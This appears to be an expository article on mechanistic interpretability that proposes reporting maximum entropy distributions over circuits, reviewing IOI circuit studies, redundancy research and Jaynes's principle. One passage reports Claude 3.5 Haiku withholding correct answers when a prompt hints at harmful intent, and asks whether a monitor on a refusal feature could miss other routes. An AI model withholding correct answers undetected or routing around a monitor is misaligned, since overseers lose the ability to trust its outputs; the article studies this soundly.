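# Maximum entropy distributions over circuit explanations of neural networks

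## Circuits, behaviour and the proposal to report a distribution

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a particular input to the output, so they change with the input. Anyone who has the network's files can read every weight and activation, but this explains very little, because there are millions or billions of these numbers and none is labelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to use these numbers to explain how a network does what it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model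 learns but not what it learns.

Much of this work tries to find a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the source of some behaviour. Behaviour here means the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs, measured in a stated way. A different circuit may fit if the inputs or the measure change.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time. The main measure was the logit difference, the raw score the model gives to "Mary" minus the score it gives to "John", and this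 difference averaged 3.56.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each has twelve attention heads, which move information between word positions, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms information at a single position. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, so each one connects to everything downstream. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 of these connections, or edges, in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Any subset of these edges is a possible circuit, and the number of subsets has nearly ten thousand digits. That number depends on how finely one divides the network, and *MechRL* (2026) points out that treating whole heads and MLPs as the units is a modelling choice.

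Wang and colleagues picked out 26 attention heads. Some respond to a name that has already appeared, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name into the output. Together they carry out a simple rule: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit is only the list of heads. The rule, together with a mapping from the heads' activations to its steps, is an interpretation of the circuit.

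### Testing a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with something uninformative. The crudest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation of earlier ones. They instead used each component's average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

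Hanna and colleagues use a third kind of replacement. They first run the model on a corrupted sentence, in which another name, such as "Sally", replaces the second "John", so that "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely to come next. Then they run the model on the original sentence, but give the edges outside the circuit their activations from the corrupted run. The output is the model's normal output on the original sentence if the circuit contains every edge, and its output on the corrupted sentence if the circuit contains none.

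Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour under such a test. Hanna and colleagues score it as (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's on the original sentences and b′ the full model's on the corrupted ones. A score of 1 means the circuit recovers everything, and 0 means it recovers nothing. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of performance. Wang and colleagues measured the gap in logit difference between the circuit and the full model. Their circuit of 26 heads fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56, so it reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

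A claim that a circuit is faithful is incomplete unless it names the kind of ablation used, because that choice sometimes decides the result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and selected twelve neurons (single units inside the MLPs) with a strong effect on the answer. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same whichever country the question named, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model depends on, and there was no sign that it removed information about any particular capital.

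Overlap is a different measure. It compares two circuits with each other: the number of edges they share, divided by the number of edges in either (researchers write this as IoU, for intersection over union). Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for two IOI circuits that share as little as possible. They got one of 1,158 edges and one of 1,289, with 96 in common out of 2,351, an overlap of 4.1%. That is close to what chance would give. Yet with every other edge set to zero, each circuit picked the right name on every test sentence. (Chen and colleagues call a subgraph that works in isolation like this a "sheaf"; it is a circuit that passes a demanding kind of ablation.)

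The result is striking, but it rests on a lenient measure. Accuracy requires only that "Mary" score above "John", by any margin, so two circuits could both meet this requirement while differing a good deal in logit difference. A stricter measure might reject one of them.

High overlap can also mislead, because circuits that share most of their components may still work differently. Hanna and colleagues compared two fast methods of finding circuits. Both produced circuits that shared most of their components with reference circuits from slower experiments, but one method's circuits were more faithful. Circuits with different components can also work equally well.

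### Three levels of underdetermination

An explanation is underdetermined when several incompatible candidates fit the evidence and meet the accepted criteria. The original IOI study already had this problem. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that copy the name into the output, performance dropped by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. They also built a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it did at least as well as the 26-head circuit.

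To separate such cases, the researchers added a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when the same parts are removed from both. The smaller circuit failed this test for several simple choices of parts, while the larger one passed. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging parts to remove, both circuits failed by similar amounts. For the 26 heads, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. Adding criteria does reduce the number of candidates, but here it did not single one out.

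The trouble arises at three levels, and it helps to keep them apart because the candidates are different things at each.

Many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. If GPT-2 small is retrained from a different random start, the new network may complete IOI sentences just as well using different internal mechanisms. Statisticians call the set of models that score within a small tolerance of the best achievable score a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of that set. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that members which agree on familiar data can disagree when conditions change. The weights of an existing network are known, so uncertainty at this level concerns what networks with a given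 behaviour are like in general.

Many circuits in one network with fixed weights can match the same behaviour, as the two nearly separate IOI circuits do. In a related case, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had no such effect. Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment, but it shows that the group matters without testing whether another group would do the same. Yavuz's own tests used smaller models and groups of twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two parts of the group with no neurons in common could each change it too. These tests show what can disrupt an answer, which is weaker than finding a full circuit that produces it.

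Many interpretations can fit one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues divide an explanation into an algorithm (the "what") and its location in the network (the "where"). They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several incompatible explanations that passed the field's usual tests.

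The IOI circuit shows how this can happen in a language model. Some of its heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and they could do so by passing on either the name itself ("avoid the word John") or its position ("avoid the word in fourth place"). On ordinary IOI sentences, both signals lead to "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested altered sentences in which the two signals conflict, and found that the model uses both but relies more on position. Researchers can therefore settle a question that the original behaviour leaves open if they think of the right experiment.

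### The proposal

The proposal is to report a probability distribution over all the circuits that match the behaviour, instead of a single circuit. To make the distribution reflect only the evidence, the analyst would use the physicist Edwin Jaynes's maximum entropy principle, which selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what is known. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes such a distribution as "maximally uncommitted about what remains uncertain". The principle also applies to weight settings, where the candidates are whole networks instead of circuits.

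If the two IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found were the only candidates, and nothing favoured either, each would get a probability of one half. The 96 edges they share would belong to the circuit with certainty, and the other 2,255 edges would each belong with a probability of one half. Somebody who ran the search once and published the result would have reported over a thousand of those 2,255 edges as part of the circuit, without qualification.

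It is not obvious what the probability of one half means. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits that run side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. The right explanation of that model includes both circuits, and giving each a probability of one half would wrongly suggest that one of them is idle. Chen and colleagues think that real language models are closer to this case than to one where only a single circuit is correct, and they regard each circuit they find as one valid realisation among many. The probabilities make most sense where the candidate explanations compete, for instance where they predict different results for an experiment not yet run. An analyst who reports a distribution over circuits has to say which situation applies.

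Reporting a distribution would mainly help readers judge how far to rely on a named mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company presents as preliminary work, contain a good test case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. They traced the effect to a single "refusal" feature, a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept. Suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%.

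The experiment is good evidence that the feature drives most of the withholding on those 129 questions. That is not enough to support a developer's claim that the model cannot withhold correct answers undetected because a monitor watches this feature. The claim also requires that there be no other route to the same behaviour, on these questions or on others. Barez and colleagues warn that finding one direction in a model's activations that controls refusal does not show that it is the only one. They also warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

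Given a distribution, the reader could add up the probability of all the matching circuits that run through the monitored feature. If the total were 0.95, the monitor would look sensible. If it were 0.4, the developer should look for the other routes before relying on the monitor. Both figures are invented, and any real one would depend heavily on which circuits the analyst counted as candidates and which observations counted as evidence.

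### Has anyone done it?

No one appears to have published a maximum entropy distribution over the circuits of a language model. Ten searches in early December 2026, most of them through preprints and the rest through the web and recent news, found none. An unpublished attempt, or one under another name, could exist.

The separate parts of this proposal do exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations as parameters of a statistical model and report their uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that circuit results seldom come with an uncertainty estimate. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, still lists Bayesian methods for inferring the graph of interactions among a model's components under future directions.

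The closest work on language models is *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), which prunes one graph of a model's internal influences under as many as 25 different settings and records how often each edge survives. This frequency measures how sensitive the edge is to the analyst's pruning thresholds. Parekh is clear that it is not the probability that the edge belongs to the true circuit.

*SymCircuit* (2026) uses similar wording and averages over circuits in a Bayesian way, but its "probabilistic circuits" are a type of statistical model unrelated to the internals of a language model. The closest precedent comes from neuroscience. *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* starts from a computation that a model of a brain circuit should perform and looks for the distribution of parameters that produce it.

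## How many circuits match the same behaviour

A distribution over circuits is worth reporting only if several circuits match the behaviour. In a very small network, researchers can check this by testing every candidate circuit. A language model has far too many candidates for that, so researchers search for examples of different circuits that work, and the circuits they find depend partly on the search method.

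### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that gave the right output on all four input combinations.

Each of those circuits also had many interpretations, about 536 on average. An interpretation here treats every neuron's activation as true or false and assigns the neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. In total, there were roughly 45,000 explanations for a network that computes a very simple function.

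The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. One way to compute XOR, for instance, is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 only if the first is true and the second is false. If a group of neurons stores the result of one of these checks, copying its activations from a run on one input pair to a run on another should have exactly the same effect on the network's output as copying that result has on the algorithm's. Across the two algorithms, the researchers found 159 mappings from steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly and included no unnecessary neurons.

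The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because a component that several functions depend on allows fewer alternatives.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* looked for the conditions that produce equivalent circuits, again in small networks that learned logical functions. Wider layers significantly increased the number of such circuits. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness. Task complexity mattered a great deal. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits went up. A network can therefore have many circuits even when it has only one causal pathway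 from input to output.

None of this gives an estimate for language models. They are much wider than these networks, which should raise the number of explanations, but they also learn many more tasks, which should lower it. XOR is also a weak test because it has only four inputs, so a circuit that works for the wrong reasons has few chances to fail.

### Searching GPT-2 for different circuits

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method gives each edge a number that sets how likely the edge is to stay in the circuit. Training adjusts these numbers, while the model's own weights stay fixed, to make the following total as small as possible:

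L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The fidelity term is large when the circuit gives wrong answers, and the sparsity term is large when it keeps many edges. The completeness term is meant to stop the edges outside the circuit from doing the task on their own. The overlap term sums the probabilities of keeping edges that an earlier search selected, so it pushes each new search away from circuits already found. The λs weight the terms.

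This method produced the two nearly separate IOI circuits. They share 96 edges, about twice the 46 that two random sets of the same sizes would share. The researchers also ran it on eight other sets of prompts, most of them about English grammar and one about Python documentation. For each set, they found two circuits that were at least 91% accurate and overlapped by between 5.1% and 11.0%.

When the researchers switched off the edges of one of the two IOI circuits and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. More than 90% of the other circuit was still there, and that circuit is perfect when it runs alone. This suggests that the two circuits are not independent backups for each other, unlike the two identical circuits in the imaginary model that Wang and colleagues describe, where removing one would do no harm. Either the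 96 edges that the IOI circuits share are essential, or the thousands of remaining edges interfere with the second circuit.

The researchers then repeated the IOI search 20 times. The resulting circuits had 928 edges on average and were 99.6% accurate. Together they used 7,382 edges, almost a quarter of the network, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the overlap penalty, 20 edges did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core.

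The 11 edges common to all 20 searches look much like a core. They are few compared with 928, but if each search had picked its edges at random, the expected number common to all 20 would be practically zero. These 11 recurred even though the method penalises reuse. With every other edge set to zero, they still give the right name more than 90% of the time.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues next tested every subset of those 11 edges and found that three edges alone reach 86.7% accuracy. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to a single attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output.

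Removing any one of the chain's three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is essential. Removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The edges lie in a row, so removing one already breaks the chain, and the further damage from removing a second must come through other connections of the same components. When the researchers banned all three edges from the search, they could not find an IOI circuit above 80% accuracy until they split the sentences by the order of the names.

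It is surprising that a circuit built on the attention head in this chain can get the answer right. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally works against the right answer. It attends to a name and then lowers that name's score, and in the intact model that name is usually "Mary".

The wiring suggests an explanation. An attention head weights each word by comparing signals from other components. The three-edge circuit cuts off those signals and keeps only the one that carries each word's identity, so the head should weight all the words equally. "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it processes would lower John's score more, and "Mary" would win. An experiment would have to confirm this. If it is right, the circuit finds the answer by a kind of counting that this head does not do in the intact model, and the circuit's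 86.7% accuracy is weak evidence of how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence.

### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many matching circuits. Every component adds its output to a running total, so suppose that each edge has a fixed effect on the model's output scores, whichever other edges are present. This effect can be written as a list of D numbers, covering every relevant score on every test sentence. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' lists, and the question is whether two different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum.

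They must, if there are more sets than distinguishable sums. Let the network have E edges and consider all the circuits with exactly s of them. If no edge changes any score by more than B, then each number in a circuit's sum lies between −sB and sB. Now divide that range into intervals of width δ, where δ is a difference too small to matter. Over all D numbers, this gives at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

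boxes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If there are more than K circuits, at least two of them share a box, and their scores differ by at most δ.

Only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given circuit, so if the average box holds more circuits than that limit, some box contains two circuits with low overlap. Both will give the same answers as the full model if their scores differ from the full model's by less than half the margin by which its top answer leads.

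The argument is valid, but its assumptions are strong. Treating each edge's effect as fixed is reasonable for small changes to a network, but the circuits in these experiments leave out about 97% of the edges. The counting step also shows only that two circuits have scores close to each other's, which could happen because both fail in the same way. The theorem assumes, without proving it, that their scores are close to the full model's.

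Chen and colleagues do not check whether GPT-2 has enough circuits for the counting step to work, and a rough calculation suggests that it does not. The theorem counts one edge for each attention head and each MLP, which makes 156 for GPT-2 small. The most possible circuits of any one size is about 6 × 10^45, at 78 edges. If only one score per sentence has to match, and the strongest edge changes a score by no more than δ, then 22 test sentences already give about 10^48 boxes. That is more boxes than circuits, so no two circuits have to share one. A stronger edge or more test sentences would increase the number of boxes further. GPT-2 may well have many matching circuits anyway, but the evidence for that comes from the searches, not the theorem.

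### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz avoided the problem of searching by choosing 12 neurons for each question and testing every subset of them. The questions need two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz gave the chosen neurons the activations they have on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

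The whole group of twelve neurons flipped the answer to 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that the smallest subset that flipped an answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model.

In 17 of 28 cases (3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma), two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer. Such pairs seem to be more common when the model is less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's raw score led by less than 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by 4 or more. Yavuz calls this link exploratory, having chosen the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen.

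The link makes sense, though. If the right answer is barely ahead, any of many small pushes can change the outcome, and some of them will come from separate sets of neurons. If it is far ahead, a successful push needs most of the strong neurons, so any two successful subsets are likely to share some. The number of alternatives then depends on the analyst's threshold as well as on how the network works.

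These numbers may be too high or too low. Yavuz found the separate subsets by comparing the scores of two words, and did not check that the model would write the other answer. For the Lion King question in Qwen, the four small subsets that Yavuz did check this way all contained the same two neurons. Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the right answer's lead, so part of the effect is general disruption. On the other hand, Yavuz searched only the 12 chosen neurons, so where no separate subsets turned up, some may exist elsewhere in the model.

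### Backup components

Some apparent alternative circuits may become active only when an experimenter disables part of the network. The backup heads in the original IOI study are the classic example. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it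 less. For replaced layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Repair of this kind distorts rankings of components, which are usually made by ablating each component in turn and measuring how much performance drops. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so a simple test that removes only her throw would show no effect, even though her rock broke the bottle.

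In the IOI circuit, the same test gave an effect of 0.74 for the backup heads and only 0.14 for the main heads. The researchers then held various later components at their normal values to stop them compensating for the ablation, and averaged the effects over many choices of components. This reversed the ranking, with 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backup heads.

Chen and colleagues reply that their circuits are not backups, because all of them are already active when the model runs normally. Their main test cannot establish this, because it sets everything outside the circuit to zero, a far heavier ablation than the ones that activate the backup heads. The test shows that the circuit can do the task when almost everything else is switched off, but not that the intact model relies on it. The head in the three-edge circuit is a reason to doubt that it does.

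Whether a backup belongs in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that would produce it if the first were removed, and they leave the question open. An explanation of how the model produced an answer can omit the backups, but one used to disable a dangerous behaviour has to include them.

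Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two search methods on 15 combinations of model and task. One looks for components that preserve a behaviour when everything else is ablated, and the other looks for components whose ablation destroys it. The first did better at preserving the behaviour in 8 of the 15 combinations, while the second did better at destroying it in 12. These results show that the two aims favour different circuits, so an analyst who puts probabilities on "the matching circuits" has to say whether those are circuits that are enough for the behaviour or circuits that the behaviour needs.

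### Circuits that the search produces

Another worry is that Chen and colleagues' search creates the variety it finds, because it penalises overlap between circuits. Without the penalty, two IOI searches from different random starting points had an overlap of 18.5% instead of 4.1%, so most of the edges still differed. Three other search methods also gave varying circuits when the researchers changed details such as the loss, the type of ablation or the names in the prompts. The penalty can exaggerate how different a typical pair of circuits is, but whether a circuit passes a test doesn't depend on how it was found.

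The more serious problem is that adding a harmless edge to a working circuit gives another working circuit, so a single mechanism can account for an astronomical number of matching circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges in their circuits may be noise. Since 11 edges are enough for more than 90% accuracy, the other 900 or so in a typical circuit add less than ten percentage points. Some of them surely matter, but two searches could easily produce circuits with low overlap just by choosing different harmless edges. To define a distribution over circuits, the analyst would have to decide whether circuits that differ only in harmless edges count as separate candidates.

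*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits with different edges may also be one mechanism. Better experiments can rule out some candidates. The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests ruled out more candidates than observation or intervention alone, but still did not determine the edges.

The overlap between the two IOI circuits also depends on the choice of units, and is 64.2% when counted by components instead of edges. Each circuit uses about 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%, so the 64.2% overlap does not establish that the same components matter in both.

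*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a similar difficulty when it compared circuits for different tasks. Circuits made of whole components consisted largely of the same MLPs whatever the task, and ablating one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task, but they varied so much between examples that the neurons they shared made up only a small fraction of each circuit.

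All the searches for alternative circuits described here used small models. Chen and colleagues repeated theirs on Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, and 20 IOI circuits shared 39 edges. Those circuits averaged only 80% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence. The largest model in which Yavuz looked for separate subsets has 1.7 billion parameters. Researchers have found backup components in models several times that size, so redundancy is probably not limited to toy networks, but they have not counted the circuits in those larger models.

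## The maximum entropy principle and the arguments for it

If several circuits match a behaviour, an analyst has to divide probability among them, and the evidence usually allows infinitely many divisions. The maximum entropy principle is a rule for choosing one. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 for problems in physics, and most arguments about it use gases, coins and dice as examples. A six-sided die is enough to show how the rule works and where the arguments for it have problems.

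### Entropy and Jaynes's rule

The entropy of a distribution p over n candidates is

H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of candidate i and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability. It reaches its highest value, log n, when every candidate has probability 1/n. For a die that maximum is log 6, or about 1.79. A die that lands only on 4 or 5, equally often, has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69.

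To apply Jaynes's principle, the analyst lists the candidate explanations and expresses existing knowledge as constraints on their probabilities. Many distributions usually satisfy these constraints, and the analyst picks the one with the highest entropy. Jaynes called this distribution "least biased" because choosing one with lower entropy would mean assuming information the analyst does not have.

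Constraints come in two kinds. An exact constraint, such as "the roll was even", excludes some candidates. The maximum entropy distribution then gives 2, 4 and 6 a probability of one third each. An expectation constraint, such as "the average roll is 4.5", excludes no face but limits which combinations of probabilities are allowed.

Physicists used the formula long before Jaynes. The statistician Cosma Shalizi tells the history in his online notebook, *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). Ludwig Boltzmann fixed the total energy of a gas and gave equal weight to every arrangement of particles with that energy. Josiah Willard Gibbs fixed only the average energy and chose the distribution with the highest entropy, which made the calculations much easier. Jaynes started from the fact that Gibbs's entropy formula is identical to Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty in communication theory.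 He concluded that Gibbs had used one case of a general rule for reasoning from incomplete information.

### Deriving the Gibbs distribution

Suppose each candidate i has a number f_i attached to it, and the analyst knows that the average of these numbers is F. The task is to make H(p) as large as possible while keeping Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i f_i = F. The standard method is to add each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number called a Lagrange multiplier:

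J = −Σ p_i log p_i + λ₀(Σ p_i − 1) + λ(Σ p_i f_i − F)

At the maximum, a tiny change in any p_i leaves J unchanged, so the derivative of J with respect to each p_i is zero:

−log p_i − 1 + λ₀ + λf_i = 0

Solving for p_i gives e^(λ₀−1) × e^(λf_i). The first factor is the same for every candidate, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The result is therefore

p_i = e^(λf_i) / Z, with Z = Σ_j e^(λf_j)

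This is the Gibbs distribution. The analyst tries values of λ until the average equals F. Entropy is strictly concave, so only one of the distributions that meet the constraints maximizes it. If the analyst knows several averages, the exponent has one term for each, with its own multiplier.

For the die, f_i is the number of spots, so under the Gibbs formula each extra spot multiplies the probability by the same factor, e^λ. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449. The table compares the resulting distribution with another that has the same average, in which each extra spot adds the same amount to the probability.

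| Face | Maximum entropy | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 |
| Entropy | 1.614 | 1.595 |

The entropies are almost equal, and without a further argument it is hard to see why the first column should be less biased than the second.

Shalizi also objects that expectation constraints always produce an exponential formula like the one above, while many distributions that statisticians meet in practice have a different form. An analyst can get any chosen distribution from the principle by constraining the average of that distribution's logarithm, but this requires knowing the distribution in advance. And when the observed average changes, the formula will generally move to the wrong neighbouring distribution.

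### Relative entropy and the reference measure

Entropy counts every candidate on the list equally, so the resulting probabilities depend on how the analyst draws up the list. Suppose someone tosses two coins and wants probabilities for the number of heads, with no constraints. If the candidates are 0, 1 and 2 heads, maximum entropy gives each a probability of one third. If the candidates are the four possible sequences, it gives each sequence one quarter. Two of the four contain exactly one head, so the probability of one head is one half.

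Relative entropy makes this choice explicit. It measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The relative entropy D(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The reference measure q is the weighting that counts as uniform before any constraint applies. The analyst chooses the distribution with the smallest relative entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. If q gives all n candidates the same weight, then D(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising entropy. For any other q, the Gibbs formula becomes p_i = q_i e^(λf_i) / Z. In the coin example, weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on 0, 1 and 2 heads give the same answers as the list of sequences.

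With no constraints, relative entropy reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q. The principle then returns the reference measure unchanged, without showing whether the analyst chose a bad one. This matters for circuits, where adding a harmless edge creates another candidate, and even more for continuous quantities such as weights, whose possible values can't be listed and counted.

### Counting long sequences

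The oldest defence of the principle needs no notion of bias, because it only counts. Imagine rolling a die n times and writing down the sequence of results. The number of different sequences with n₁ ones, n₂ twos and so on is

W = n! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!)

For large n, log n! is close to n log n − n. Putting this into the formula gives log W ≈ nH(f), where f is the list of frequencies n₁/n, n₂/n and so on. About e^(nH(f)) sequences therefore share the frequencies f.

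Because n multiplies the entropy, a small difference in entropy makes a very large difference to the number of sequences. The entropies of the two distributions in the table differ by only 0.018, but over 1,000 rolls, tens of millions of times as many sequences have the frequencies in the first column as have the frequencies in the second. Jaynes's concentration theorem generalises this result. As n grows, nearly all the sequences that satisfy the constraint have frequencies close to the maximum entropy probabilities.

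Oikonomou and Grünwald (2015), in *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, show the effect beginning to appear in a very small case. Five balls can be put into three bins in 243 ways, which produce 21 different sets of counts. The six most even sets (two, two and one, or three, one and one, in any order) account for 150 of the 243 ways. Only three of the ways put all the balls in one bin.

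Earlier versions of the theorem described what happens as n goes to infinity and required the constraint to hold exactly, which limited their practical use. Oikonomou and Grünwald calculate how large n has to be for a given degree of concentration and allow the constraint to hold only approximately. If the approximation is too loose, the frequencies may no longer concentrate.

Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) proved a related theorem about a single roll in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*. If independent rolls have a known average, the probabilities for any one of them approach the Gibbs form as the number of rolls grows. An example with 1,000 rolls that total 4,500 shows why. If the first roll was a 6, the other 999 must total 4,494, and if it was a 1, they must total 4,499. With a fair die, 999 rolls typically total about 3,500, so more sequences total 4,494 than 4,499. The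 ratio is about 6.4 to 1, which is also the ratio between the probabilities of a 6 and a 1 in the table.

These are proofs, so only their premises can be disputed. There must be many rolls, every sequence must be equally likely before the average is known, and the average must be all that the analyst learns. The second premise describes a fair die that happened to average 4.5, but anyone who saw that average over 1,000 rolls would conclude that the die was loaded. The sequences from a loaded die are not equally likely, and its frequencies could match either column of the table, or neither. If the die were known to start with some other distribution, the frequencies would concentrate around the distribution closest to it in relative entropy, among those that average 4.5. The argument therefore takes the reference measure as given.

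According to Jaynes, maximum entropy predicts the observed frequencies if the analyst has included every constraint that operates in the experiment, so a failed prediction shows that some constraint is missing. This is a sensible way to test a model, but it treats the maximum entropy distribution as a hypothesis that data can refute, which is a more modest role than "least biased" suggests.

Shalizi argues that when maximum entropy works, it works as "a short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances", not because of a general logic of inference. A physicist who can measure only the temperature and pressure of a gas is in those circumstances, but a statistician who has a record of every die roll has no reason to discard everything except the average.

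Many questions also involve no repetition, such as which of several explanations of one event is correct. In 1962, Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes an argument that doesn't require repetition. The analyst imagines dividing the total probability into many small, equal pieces and throwing them at random into equal-sized buckets, one for each candidate. If the result breaks a constraint, the analyst empties the buckets and starts again. The most likely result that satisfies the constraints is the maximum entropy distribution.

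Wallis's version applies to one-off questions because the repeated throws it relies on are imaginary. It still assumes buckets of equal size, which is again a choice of reference measure. The maximum entropy distribution is the one that blind throwing would produce most often, but an analyst needs a further reason to think that blind throwing is a good guide to which explanation is true.

### Requirements of consistency

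In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson instead asked what any reasonable rule for revising a distribution would have to do, and then worked out which rules qualify. Each rule they considered takes a prior distribution, which serves as the reference measure, and new information in the form of constraints. It produces a new distribution by maximizing or minimizing some function, and they wanted to find out which function.

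Shore and Johnson required the rule to give a single answer, and to give the same answer whatever coordinates the analyst uses to describe the candidates. Their third requirement, subset independence, applies to separate groups within one list of candidates. If an analyst learns one thing about the odd faces of a die and another about the even faces, she should get the same answer whether she works out each group separately or all six faces together. The last requirement, system independence, applies to separate objects. If she learns the average roll of each of two dice, she should get the same answer whether she treats the dice separately or considers all 36 pairs of rolls at once.

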